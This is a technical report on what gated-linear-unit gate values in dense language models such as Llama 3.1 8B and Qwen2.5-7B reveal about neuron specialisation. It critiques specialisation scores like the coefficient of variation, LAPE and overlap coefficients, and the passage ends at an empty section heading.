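# What GLU Gate Activations Show About Neuron Specialisation in Dense Language Models

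## What a gated neuron computes

A gated linear unit (GLU) is a neural network operation in which one number, the gate, scales another. Most current large language models use GLUs in their feed-forward layers, where each of several hundred thousand artificial neurons has its own gate. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the gate values while the model processes text, and researchers have done so over dozens of tasks to see how activity spreads across the neurons. Some gates open about equally for every task, while others open mainly for particular kinds of input. Whether a neuron with a selective gate is a specialist depends on what the gate controls and on what the model loses without that neuron.

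### From text to neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A later layer has access to an earlier layer's result only because that result is still in the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token that might come next.

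In each layer, attention carries information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. The MLP expands the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the list back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is one neuron. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists 32 layers for Llama 3.1 8B with 14,336 neurons in each, which makes about 459,000 neurons. The neurons' weights make up about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters.

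Llama 3.1 8B is a dense model, meaning that it runs every one of those neurons for every token. A mixture of experts (MoE) instead splits the feed-forward layer into blocks, the experts, and adds a small router that scores the blocks for each token. Only the k blocks with the highest scores run:

y = Σ r_i(x) E_i(x), summed over the top k blocks

Here E_i(x) is the output of block i and r_i(x) is the weight that the router assigns to it. Many MoEs also have a shared expert, which runs for every token. Each layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has a shared expert of 2,112 neurons and 128 routed experts of 704 neurons each. For each token, the layer uses the shared expert and eight routed experts, which together contain about 8% of its neurons.

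Most of the leading open models are now MoEs, as Shabalin and Piotrowski note, but dense models are interesting because they have no router. If a neuron in a dense model is inactive on some token, the cause is its own weights and input vector. Nobody sorted the neurons into blocks beforehand either, so any division of labour among them must have arisen in training. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExpertWeaver* that such a division exists, and that gate values reveal it clearly enough to split a dense model into experts after training.

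### The layer as a sum of neurons

The gated layer in most of these models has the form

y = (Swish(xW_gate) ⊙ xW_up) W_down

The input x is the residual-stream vector, rescaled by a normalisation step. Multiplying x by the matrix W_gate gives one number per neuron, and multiplying it by W_up gives another. The nonlinear function Swish is applied to each number from W_gate, and the two lists are then multiplied entry by entry, which the symbol ⊙ denotes. W_down maps the resulting list to a shorter vector.

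An older design had only two matrices and no multiplication between lists. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the GLU in 2016 for convolutional language models, with a sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) on the gate. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) put it into the feed-forward layer of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and tried several other functions in place of the sigmoid. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error) was 1.677 for the standard ungated layer and 1.636 for the version with Swish. That gap is several times the spread between repeated shorter runs. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence".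 *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Researchers adopted the gate in language models because it lowered the loss. They did not design it to label what a neuron does, so using it that way needs separate evidence.

The matrix formula hides how simple the layer is. Column j of W_gate is a vector g_j, column j of W_up is a vector u_j, and row j of W_down is a vector d_j. With these the same computation becomes

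y = Σ_j Swish(g_j · x) (u_j · x) d_j

Each gated neuron consists of a gate vector, an up vector and a down vector, which Zhao and colleagues together call a neuron slice. The layer's output is exactly the sum of the neurons' separate contributions. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) writes out the same kind of sum for models of protein sequences, so the decomposition does not depend on the data being text. Because slices within a layer do not interact, one can reorder them or group them into blocks in any way without changing the output, and errors arise only if some blocks are skipped.

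Three quantities in the formula need separate names. The gate value is Swish(g_j · x), and the up value is u_j · x. Their product, the gated product, scales the down vector before it is added to the residual stream. *Prox* (2026), a method for skipping neurons to save computation, gives each quantity its own symbol, but much of the literature is less precise. Zhao and colleagues use "activation" for the gate value, while Shabalin and Piotrowski use it for the gated product, so two papers can report different activations for the same neuron without contradicting each other.

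One reason to study single neurons is that Swish acts on each of them separately, so their coordinates cannot be freely rotated. Elhage and colleagues point out that in the residual stream, by contrast, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components in Llama 3.1 8B that reproduces the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates taken from the layer's output, and with a better selection method about 200 neurons reproduced the choice almost perfectly. However, the researchers selected neurons by their effect on the output, without using their gate values.

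### How far a gate opens

Swish, which many papers call SiLU, multiplies a number by its own sigmoid:

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

For large positive z, the denominator is close to 1, so Swish returns nearly z. For large negative z, the result shrinks towards zero. In between, the function dips to a minimum of about −0.278 near z = −1.28. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes this shape. ReLU, the older standard function, keeps positive numbers and turns every negative number into exactly zero. Swish almost never returns exactly zero, and *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) sets out that its value is strictly negative for every negative input.

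The table follows one neuron whose up value stays at −3 while its gate input, g_j · x, varies.

| Gate input | ReLU | Swish (gate value) | Gated product with Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.97 | −14.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.10 |

At a gate input of 2, the gate is open, with a value of 1.76. If the up value is −3, the product is −5.28, so the layer subtracts 5.28 times the neuron's down vector from the residual stream. If the up value were +3, the layer would add the same amount. When the gate is open, the neuron has a large effect if the up value is also large, and the sign of the up value determines the direction of that effect.

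Both directions occur in practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when a gated product is strong, the gate input is positive and the up value is positive about as often as negative. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" through a negative product. Its gate opens if the residual stream does not already point to "when", and its up value is negative if words about time seem likely to follow. Across the 12 models they examined, the gate and up vectors of most neurons are nearly orthogonal, so they pick up different aspects of the input.

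In the lower rows of the table, a gate input of −1 gives a gate value of −0.27. This flips the sign of the product, so the neuron adds a little of its down vector where it previously subtracted a lot. With ReLU it would contribute nothing. These small contributions can matter. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set only the negative gate inputs to zero, in about 1% of the neurons in each layer, and three models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families became markedly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. "Closed" is therefore a loose description of a Swish gate, and the sign and scale of what passes through it will need attention later.

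SwiGLU, the most common variant, is a GLU with Swish on the gate. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use it. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces Swish with GELU, a function with a very similar curve and a similar dip below zero. ReGLU uses ReLU, so its gates can shut completely.

### Why the gate looks like a signal

A gate value near zero keeps the neuron's output small for almost any up value. Gate values are nearly all on one side of zero, ranging from −0.28 upwards with no upper limit, and a larger value means a more open gate. Up values can't be ranked by strength in the same way, since −3 and +3 are equally strong. The gate value is therefore the obvious candidate for a single measure of how much the model is using a neuron on a given token, and it requires no extra computation.

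Measurements from very small models partly support this. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) trained SwiGLU models and looked at gate inputs above roughly 0.88. In the model with 30 million parameters, only 5% of gate inputs were that high, but they accounted for 55% of the total squared size of the gated products. Most neurons are therefore nearly inactive on most tokens, and a large part of the layer's activity comes from a few gates with high inputs. This experiment can't settle whether the proportions are similar in models hundreds of times larger.

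Zhao and colleagues tested the gate more directly, and in full-sized models. For every token, they kept the half of the neurons with the largest absolute gate values and silenced the rest. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 72.8 to 68.2 for Llama 3 8B and from 75.2 to 72.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. Wanda and SparseGPT, two established methods that delete half of the weights, reduced the Llama model's score to 66.3 and 66.7. The comparison somewhat favours the gate method, because it can select different neurons for each token, while Wanda and SparseGPT delete weights permanently. Still, silencing half of the neurons based on gate values alone reduced scores only modestly, which shows that the gate value carries real information about how much a neuron matters for a given token.

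When Ge and colleagues removed the strongly positive part of the gate's range from a trained model, its predictions became much worse. But when they trained new models from the start with a gate that falls back to zero for large inputs, their loss was within about 0.1% of the SwiGLU models' loss, even though the new models used their gates quite differently. A pattern of gate values may therefore describe how one particular network came to use its neurons, and an equally capable network need not share it.

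The rest of this report is about what we can infer about a neuron's function from its gate values. Researchers first record activations on a collection of texts called a calibration set. Zhao and colleagues used five samples from each of 42 tasks in Flan-v2, a large collection of written instructions and answers, and averaged each neuron's gate values over the tokens of each sample. One can use such averages to score how specialised a neuron is, but the score is limited by the choice of texts. For example, a neuron that responds only to Finnish will look idle if the set contains no Finnish.

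A neuron may also be polysemantic, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as responding to several unrelated properties of the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model example passages for two neurons and had it judge which neuron another passage belonged to. The model did well when all the passages came from the neurons' strongest activations, and noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. An average gate value mixes strong and weak responses, so it can obscure a speciality that is clear in the neuron's strongest activations.

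*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, separates methods that describe a model from methods that intervene in it. Recording gate values only describes it. Suppose a gate opens on legal documents. The neuron might contribute to legal reasoning, or it might respond to long sentences, which legal documents also contain. The usual way to find out more is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with a fixed value, either zero or its average over some set of texts, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Zero is simpler, but Arora and colleagues warn that it can push the network into a state unlike any it normally enters, in which case some of the damage comes from the intervention itself.

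## Turning gate values into a specialisation score

For a text of 500 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B computes about 230 million gate values, 500 for each neuron. Before researchers can call a neuron consistent or specialised, they have to reduce its gate values to a single score and choose a cut-off. Researchers use several scores, and which neurons count as specialised often depends on the score.

### The coefficient of variation

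Zhao and colleagues start with each neuron's average gate value on each sample. For neuron j and sample s, this is

a_js = mean of Swish(g_j · x) over all tokens x in s

The list of these averages over all samples is the neuron's activation profile. With 48 tasks and five samples per task, it has 240 entries. To turn the profile into a score, they use the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

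CV_j = σ_j / (μ_j + ε)

Here μ_j is the mean of the neuron's average activations across tasks, σ_j is their standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron counts as specialised if its CV is above 0.6.

A neuron that averages 1.6 on half of the tasks and 0.4 on the other half has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so its CV is 0.6. A neuron at the cut-off may therefore respond four times as strongly to one half of the tasks as to the other. Dividing by the mean removes the scale, so a neuron with averages of 0.016 and 0.004 gets the same score, even though its gate is barely open on any task.

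Another simple case is a neuron that is equally active on k of N tasks and has an average of zero on the rest. Its CV is √((N − k)/k), which gives these values for 48 tasks:

| Tasks on which the neuron is active | CV |
|---|---|
| 48 | 0 |
| 47 | 0.15 |
| 36 | 0.58 |
| 35 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 6.86 |

The last value, √47, is the highest possible CV for 48 tasks if no average is negative, so a cut-off of 0.6 is low. It counts a neuron that is fully active on 35 of the 48 tasks as specialised, along with neurons that respond to a single task. The score also favours neurons whose gates open for only one task over neurons whose gates close for only one. A neuron whose gate closes for one task and stays open for the other 47 separates that task just as cleanly as a neuron whose gate opens only for that task, but its CV is only 0.15.

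Zhao and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.6 by trying several values and keeping the one whose resulting MoE scored best on MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects). A range of values worked about as well, and 0.6 need not mark a natural gap between two groups of neurons. Their method uses the cut-off only to help set the size of each layer's shared expert, which they then fill with the neurons that have the largest average activation, whatever their CV. A good MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that the label is right for any particular neuron.

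### What an average can hide

A neuron with a gate value of 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest has the same average, 0.1, as a neuron with a gate value of 0.1 on every token. No score computed only from these averages can distinguish the two, even though the first might respond to a rare word and the second is weakly and constantly active.

Averages also depend on the length of the text. The Flan-v2 tasks include classifying the sentiment of tweets and summarising sets of news articles. If a neuron has a gate value of 10 on one token and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.33 for a tweet of 30 tokens and 0.01 for an article of 1,000 tokens. Its CV across such tasks would be high, although it activated once in each text, with the same gate value.

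The sign of the gate value causes a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues define the CV using a neuron's average absolute activation, but their step-by-step procedure averages the signed gate values. With Swish, these two averages can differ a lot, because most gate values are slightly negative. For example, a neuron might have a gate value of 2 when the gate is open and −0.1 otherwise, with the gate open on 5% of tokens in half of the tasks and on 10% in the other half.

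| | Average at 5% open | Average at 10% open | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gate values | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Absolute gate values | 0.195 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

If a neuron's many small negative gate values almost cancel its few large positive ones, the neuron counts as specialised when the score uses signed values, but as consistent when the score uses absolute values.

As the signed mean approaches zero, the CV can grow without limit. If the mean is negative, so is the CV, and the neuron counts as consistent however much its activity varies. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports means near zero for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond differently to one language. For every group except the English one, the average gate value on the remaining languages was between −0.04 and 0.05.

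Zhao and colleagues are also inconsistent about the number of tasks, which they give as 48 in one place and 42 in another. Their table of all 48 lists only 39 datasets. Counting the three rounds of ANLI and the two parts of ARC separately would give 42. They use five samples per task in the main experiments but mention ten in their tests of the calibration set. The number of tasks hardly matters for the score, since the highest possible CV is 6.9 with 48 tasks and 6.4 with 42. A more serious ambiguity is that they define the CV over tasks but later compute it from the activation profile, whose entries are samples.

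### Chance differences between tasks

With five samples per task, a neuron's task averages would differ by chance even if the neuron had no preference for any task. Suppose the sample averages are independent and have a CV of c. Averaging five of them divides the random variation by √5, so the CV across tasks that comes from noise alone is about

c / √5

This reaches 0.6 when c is 1.34. A neuron can have that c just by being equally active in a random 36% of samples and inactive in the rest. It might respond to dates, for example, if dates appear in about a third of the samples in every task. Such a neuron is selective, but not for a task, and it would exceed the cut-off by chance about half the time.

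More data would reduce this problem. With ten samples per task, c would have to be 1.90 for noise to produce a CV of 0.6. With 50 samples per task, noise would produce a CV of only about 0.19 in a neuron with a c of 1.34.

If the CV is computed over samples instead, there is no averaging within tasks to reduce the noise, and a c of 0.6 is enough. A neuron reaches that value if it is inactive in about 26% of samples and equally active in the others. A CV over samples also doesn't use the task labels. Assigning the samples to tasks at random would give the same score, so a high value only means that the neuron's activity is uneven.

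To test a CV over tasks, one can reassign the samples to tasks at random, recompute the CV, and repeat this many times. If the real CV is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is no good evidence that the neuron is more active on some tasks than on others. Even if the real CV is higher, the cause can be the instructions and layout that samples from the same task tend to share, rather than the skill they require.

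### How often the gate opens

Research on multilingual models often uses a score based on how frequently a gate opens, which avoids averaging gate values altogether. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, treat a neuron as active on a token if its gate value is above zero. For each language k, they compute the activation rate p_k, the share of tokens on which the neuron is active. They then divide each rate by the sum of the rates over all languages and take the entropy of the result:

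q_k = p_k / Σ p_l, summed over all languages l

LAPE = −Σ q_k ln q_k, summed over all languages k

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread, so a low LAPE means the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. If a neuron has the same activation rate in four languages, each q_k is 0.25 and the score is ln 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). With rates of 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the score drops to about 0.61. The score would be zero if the neuron were active in only one language.

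Tang and colleagues used about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, so noise is a much smaller concern here than with five samples per task. They studied seven languages, for which the highest possible score is 1.95, and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. That cutoff largely determines how many neurons they call language-specific, so the count can't be used to estimate how much of the model is specialised.

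Dividing by the sum removes the overall level of activity. Rates of 0.008, 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.0005 also give 0.61, although this neuron is almost never active. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues require an activation rate in at least one language that reaches the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A neuron that is active on 2% of French tokens and never in any other language would have the lowest possible LAPE, zero, but would fail this requirement. The method therefore favours neurons that stay active through much of a language, and would leave out a neuron that responds to a single French word.

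The score also depends on which languages are compared, as Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. If the neuron with rates of 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 is also tested on a fifth language, closely related to the first, and has a rate of 0.8 there too, its LAPE rises from 0.61 to 1.02, although the neuron hasn't changed. The CV has the same weakness. Among 48 tasks, a neuron active only on translation has a CV of 3.9 if three tasks involve translation, and 2.6 if six do.

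### When a neuron counts as active

An activation rate requires a rule for what counts as active. ReLU's exact zeros provide an obvious rule, but Swish and GELU have no natural boundary, and the choice of rule can change the measured rate from nearly all neurons to a small minority. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports how many values are exactly zero in models that share a design but use different activation functions. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counts gate values with a magnitude above 0.001. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) checks whether the input to Swish is positive, which is equivalent to checking whether the gate value is above zero.

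| Rule for "active" | Model | Share active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exactly zero | 1.5B model with ReLU | 5.2% | *Stochastic activations* |
| Not exactly zero | 1.5B model with Swish | over 99.99% | *Stochastic activations* |
| Magnitude above 0.001 | Mixtral 8x7B (Swish) | 99.6% | Lo and colleagues |
| Magnitude above 0.001 | DeepSeekMoE (Swish) | 99.7% | Lo and colleagues |
| Magnitude above 0.001 | Grok-1 (GELU) | 25.3% | Lo and colleagues |
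| Above zero | Llama 2 (Swish) | about 30% | *Mixture-of-Channels* |
| Above zero | Llama 3.1 8B (Swish) | about 25% | *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* |

These figures are not enough to conclude that Grok-1 uses its neurons far more selectively than Mixtral, because Lo and colleagues measured them on a single six-word phrase and the two models' activation functions approach zero at very different speeds. For negative inputs, Mixtral's Swish stays above 0.001 in magnitude until the gate input falls below about −9.1, whereas Grok-1's GELU does so only until about −3.4. A gate input of −5 therefore counts as active in Mixtral and inactive in Grok-1. The models may well differ in their gate inputs too, but the percentages don't measure that difference.

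A cut-off at zero avoids this problem, because Swish and GELU outputs have the same sign as their inputs. But a gate value of 0.01 then counts as fully active and −0.27 as inactive, although the second is much larger in magnitude. Even with this cut-off, the share of active neurons in Llama 3.1 8B varies from 16% to 48% between layers. A single minimum activation rate for the whole model is therefore easier to meet in some layers than in others, which could affect where researchers find language-specific neurons.

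Mondal and colleagues replaced the zero threshold with the 90th percentile. They score a neuron's relevance to a language by how often its activation exceeds that percentile, then select the neurons with the highest rates. Their formula takes the percentile from the same neuron's values in the same language, so every neuron would exceed it about 10% of the time. They probably used the overall distribution of activations instead, as the accompanying text suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, this method and LAPE selected largely different neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages and describes it as highly dependent on two thresholds, one for the activation rate and one for the share of neurons to keep.

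Another option is to choose the cutoff by its effect on the model's performance. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) rank a layer's values by magnitude for each token. They keep the largest values until these make up a chosen fraction of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. Their critical sparsity is the largest share of values they can remove while the model retains at least 99% of its original performance. It varied substantially between tasks and tended to be higher in larger models. A neuron's activation rate could then be the share of tokens on which its value is kept. Whether a neuron counts as active would depend on the other neurons in its layer, since a gate value of 0.5 might be among the largest on one token and negligible on another.

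### Comparing whole distributions

Both averages and activation rates reduce all of a neuron's gate values on a language to one number before comparing languages. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*, the researchers instead compare the full distributions. If p_k(v) is the probability density of gate value v on language k, the overlap coefficient of two languages k and l is

S(k, l) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_l(v)) dv

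The overlap is the area that the two curves share. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. With an overlap of 0.40, someone who knows both distributions and sees one gate value will correctly guess which of two equally likely languages it came from 80% of the time at best. For two bell curves of equal width, an overlap of 0.40 means that their centres are about 1.7 standard deviations apart.

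To estimate the overlaps, the researchers recorded gate values on 100,000 tokens in each of seven languages and sorted them into histograms with 400 bins. For each neuron, they split the languages into two groups to minimise the highest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other. They selected the neuron if this overlap was below a cut-off, and associated it with the languages in the smaller group. They set the cut-off as a percentile, as in LAPE, and it came to 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B. Using anywhere from 50 to 800 bins gave almost the same neurons.

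Overlap has the clearest advantage over activation rates when all of a neuron's gate values are on one side of zero. If a neuron's gate value is always near 0.5 on English text and near 3 on Japanese text, its activation rate is 100% in both languages, so LAPE doesn't distinguish between them. The overlap between the two sets of values, however, is close to zero. The same can happen when all the values are negative. The choice of score greatly affects which neurons are selected. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the overlap method found 2,972 that were specific to a single language, but only 989 neurons were on both lists.

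LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English, while the overlap method assigned 188. Of those 188, 70% had a negative average gate value on English text. The 188 neurons are mostly less active on English than on other languages, yet replacing their gate values with averages from the other languages makes the model much worse at English. The CV would probably also miss many of them. The selected English neurons had a typical average of 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other six languages, and a neuron with those averages has a CV of 0.37, well under the cut-off of 0.6. The selected French neurons had a typical average of 1.13 on French and −0.03 on the other languages, which gives a CV of 3.0.

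The overlap coefficient can be high even when two languages are easy to separate by their gate inputs, because Swish can map very different inputs to the same negative gate value. For example, inputs of −0.1 and −4.55 both give about −0.048. The method also needs far more text than a few samples per task. With 100,000 independent tokens per language, chance would lower the measured overlap of two identical distributions by no more than about 0.04. With a few hundred tokens, many of the 400 bins would be nearly empty, and identical distributions could look quite different.

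The overlap coefficient measures how well a neuron's gate values separate two languages but ignores how far apart those values are. If a gate value is always −0.01 on one language and −0.02 on another, the overlap is zero, just as it would be for values of 0 and 5. The researchers tried two measures that account for distance, the Wasserstein distance and the energy distance. These ranked the neurons with the most variable gate values first, and the resulting selections were larger and quite different. Three other measures that, like the overlap, depend only on the shapes of the distributions gave nearly the same selection as the original method. The selection therefore depends little on which of these shape-based measures is used, but because they all ignore distance, their agreement doesn't show that the selected neurons have a large effect on the layer's output.

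## Which neurons respond everywhere and which respond selectively

Zhao and colleagues used gate values to compare 48 Flan-v2 tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, a dense model from Alibaba. The tasks belong to ten clusters, such as reading comprehension, summarisation, translation and sentiment analysis. Some neurons were highly active on every task. Others were active mainly on groups of related tasks, and these selective neurons were most common in the middle layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a dense model already contains something like a mixture of experts (MoE), with a shared core and a set of specialists. But the neurons active on every task could be responding to a constant part of the input, and the selective ones could be responding to wording and length, which are similar in prompts for related tasks.

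### Neurons active on every task

The evidence for a common core is a heat map of one middle layer, in which some neurons are highly active on every task. Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that these neurons encode knowledge that doesn't depend on the task. They don't report how many of these neurons there are, and the heat map can show only that the gates are open.

In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) measured a similar core in Llama 3.2 3B. They ran 100 prompts from each of three datasets, covering everyday physics questions, news summarisation and translation from German. In each layer, they selected the 40% of neurons with the largest absolute activations. Any two tasks shared about 70% of their selected neurons, and all three shared about 60%. If the selections were random, two tasks would share 40% and all three would share 16%, so the overlap is well above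 chance.

The same paper argues that each task also has neurons of its own, but its figures don't support this well. When Kabakibo and colleagues split each dataset into ten chunks of ten prompts, chunks from the same task had between 59% and 70% of their top neurons in common. That is no more than the overlap between different tasks, although smaller chunks are noisier. They also give a much lower figure for the overlap between tasks, 24–26%, and don't explain why it differs from 70%. They may have used another measure there, the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. For two random sets that each contain a fraction f of the neurons, it is about

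f / (2 − f)

With f = 0.4, this gives 0.25. An overlap of 24–26% would then mean that the top neurons of different tasks are unrelated, which would contradict the existence of a common core.

### A constant part of the input

A gate can stay open on every task simply because part of its input never changes. Let m be the average of the layer's input vector over a large body of text, and let δ be the difference between the current token's vector and that average. The gate input is then

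g · x = g · m + g · δ

The term g · m is the same for every token, so only g · δ varies with the text. Suppose three neurons differ only in g · m, and that for each of them g · δ is −1 on half of the tasks and +1 on the other half.

| Constant term g · m | Gate value on one half | Gate value on the other half | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.93 | 5.99 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.76 | 3.93 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.76 | 1.00 |

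All three gate inputs change by 2 between the two halves, so the neurons are about equally sensitive to the task. But with the cut-off of 0.6, only the neuron with the smallest constant counts as specialised. A neuron can therefore count as consistent because its baseline is high, even if its gate responds to the task as much as a specialised neuron's does.

Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found that the constant term is substantial in trained models. In Phi-2, which has ungated neurons, the average residual-stream vector is between 33% and 44% as long as a typical one in layers 2 to 28. In two SwiGLU models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B, the constant term g · m was negative for the typical neuron in every sampled layer, so it mostly keeps gates closed unless something in the text opens them. When Tuomi removed the residual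 stream's component in the direction of its average at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the activation rate rose by 30 percentage points, whereas removing a component of the same size in a random direction changed it by 0.01 points.

A neuron whose gate is open on every task would be an exception to this pattern. Its gate vector might point towards m instead of away from it, or its gate might open for something that all the prompts happen to contain. Tuomi did not look for such neurons, and Zhao and colleagues did not separate the two terms. Checking would take little compute. One could average the input vectors over the calibration set, take the dot product of the result with each gate vector, and see whether the gates in the core would be open on the average input alone. If they would, general knowledge is not needed to explain their steady activity. The neurons could still be useful, because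 the up value can vary from token to token while the gate stays open.

The average input also shifts somewhat with the kind of text. In Phi-2, the average inputs for prose and new prose had a cosine similarity of 0.97–0.98 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.76–0.84 for prose and code. Because this shift changes the inputs of thousands of gates at once, it may account for some of the difference between two tasks and would make many neurons look selective together.

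### Why related tasks form blocks

To study the selective neurons, Zhao and colleagues truncated and normalised the activations, then computed how similar they were for each pair of tasks. They plotted the results in a grid with related tasks next to each other. Bright squares along the diagonal show that tasks from the same cluster tend to activate the same neurons. The paper does not quantify how much more similar the activations are for related tasks.

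Related tasks share more than the skill they require, and any of their other similarities could produce a bright square. Two of the six reading comprehension tasks are versions 1 and 2 of SQuAD, which use the same Wikipedia passages. Prompts for natural language inference all present two sentences and ask whether one follows from the other, usually with the same few answer choices. Prompts within a cluster can also be similar in length. The translation cluster pairs English with French, German and Romanian, so a neuron that opens on foreign words would look like a translation specialist.

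After converting the model into an MoE, Zhao and colleagues also ran 20 samples each from sources such as GitHub code and scientific papers, and recorded which experts the router selected. In layer 0, each kind of text used a broad range of experts, though the patterns were still distinguishable. In layer 23, each used a small and distinct set, so the selectivity isn't limited to Flan-v2 prompts. It could still reflect either skills or surface features, because code and scientific prose differ in almost every word and symbol.

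In *SEAP* (AAAI 2026), Liang, Wang and colleagues found a similar trend with depth in Llama 2 7B. They used 12 benchmarks, including tests of programming, mathematics, commonsense reasoning and factual knowledge. When they plotted the model's hidden states (the vectors passed between layers), the tasks were mixed in early layers and formed increasingly clear clusters in later ones. They also compared two datasets from each category and found that both produced large values in the same dimensions of the vectors entering the feed-forward layers.

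These measurements are of the input to the gates, not the gate values. A gate can distinguish two tasks only if its input does, so the clusters make task-selective neurons possible but don't show that they exist. Liang and colleagues' use of the clusters also suggests that surface features would be enough to tell the categories apart. Their method removes different parts of the model for each category, and a small classifier chooses the category from the prompt's initial hidden states. The method works only if those states show whether a prompt is about code or mathematics before the model has done most of its processing.

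### Different layers for tasks and languages

Zhao and colleagues found that most neurons in the first and last layers had a low CV, while CVs in the middle layers ranged widely and many were high. Their converted model has larger shared experts in the first and last layers, but they set the sizes with a formula that uses the CVs, so the sizes don't separately confirm the finding.

Language-specific neurons have almost the opposite distribution. Tang and colleagues identified about 23,000 of them in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The second layer had about 7,000, roughly a quarter of its neurons. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, or 0.3% of the neurons in each layer, and each of the last four layers had more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers translate each language into a common internal form, and that the last layers turn the result back into words in the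 right language.

In *Unraveling Babel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found the same arrangement with a different method. They sorted the neurons of each layer into 256 groups with similar up vectors, and for each token they counted roughly the top 10% of groups in the whole model as active. Groups that were active on at least 5% of tokens in all nine languages tested were mainly in the middle layers, which were layers 2 to 26 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. The 5% threshold is lenient, because this definition makes the average group active on about 10% of tokens. The pattern was similar in two sizes of Llama 3 and in Mistral 7B.

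The results for tasks and languages can both be true, because the Flan-v2 tasks cover only a few European languages. The first and last layers of Qwen2.5-7B may therefore contain many language-specific neurons that Zhao and colleagues couldn't detect. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found neurons important for grammar and word meaning in early layers as well as later ones, while neurons important for reasoning were mostly in the middle and later layers. These locations are consistent with both the task and the language distributions.

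A low CV in an early layer could also mean that the gates are almost always closed. In the shallowest layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B that Tuomi sampled, the activation rate was 0.4%. A neuron that is almost never active is likely to have a negative signed average on every task. Its CV is then negative too, so Zhao and colleagues would count it as universal. Plotting each layer's activation rates next to its CVs would show whether this happened.

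Liang and colleagues found the clearest task clusters in late layers, where Zhao and colleagues found little selectivity. The residual stream can explain this, because it retains task differences from earlier layers even if the neurons in late layers respond about equally to every task.

### Language family, script or tokens

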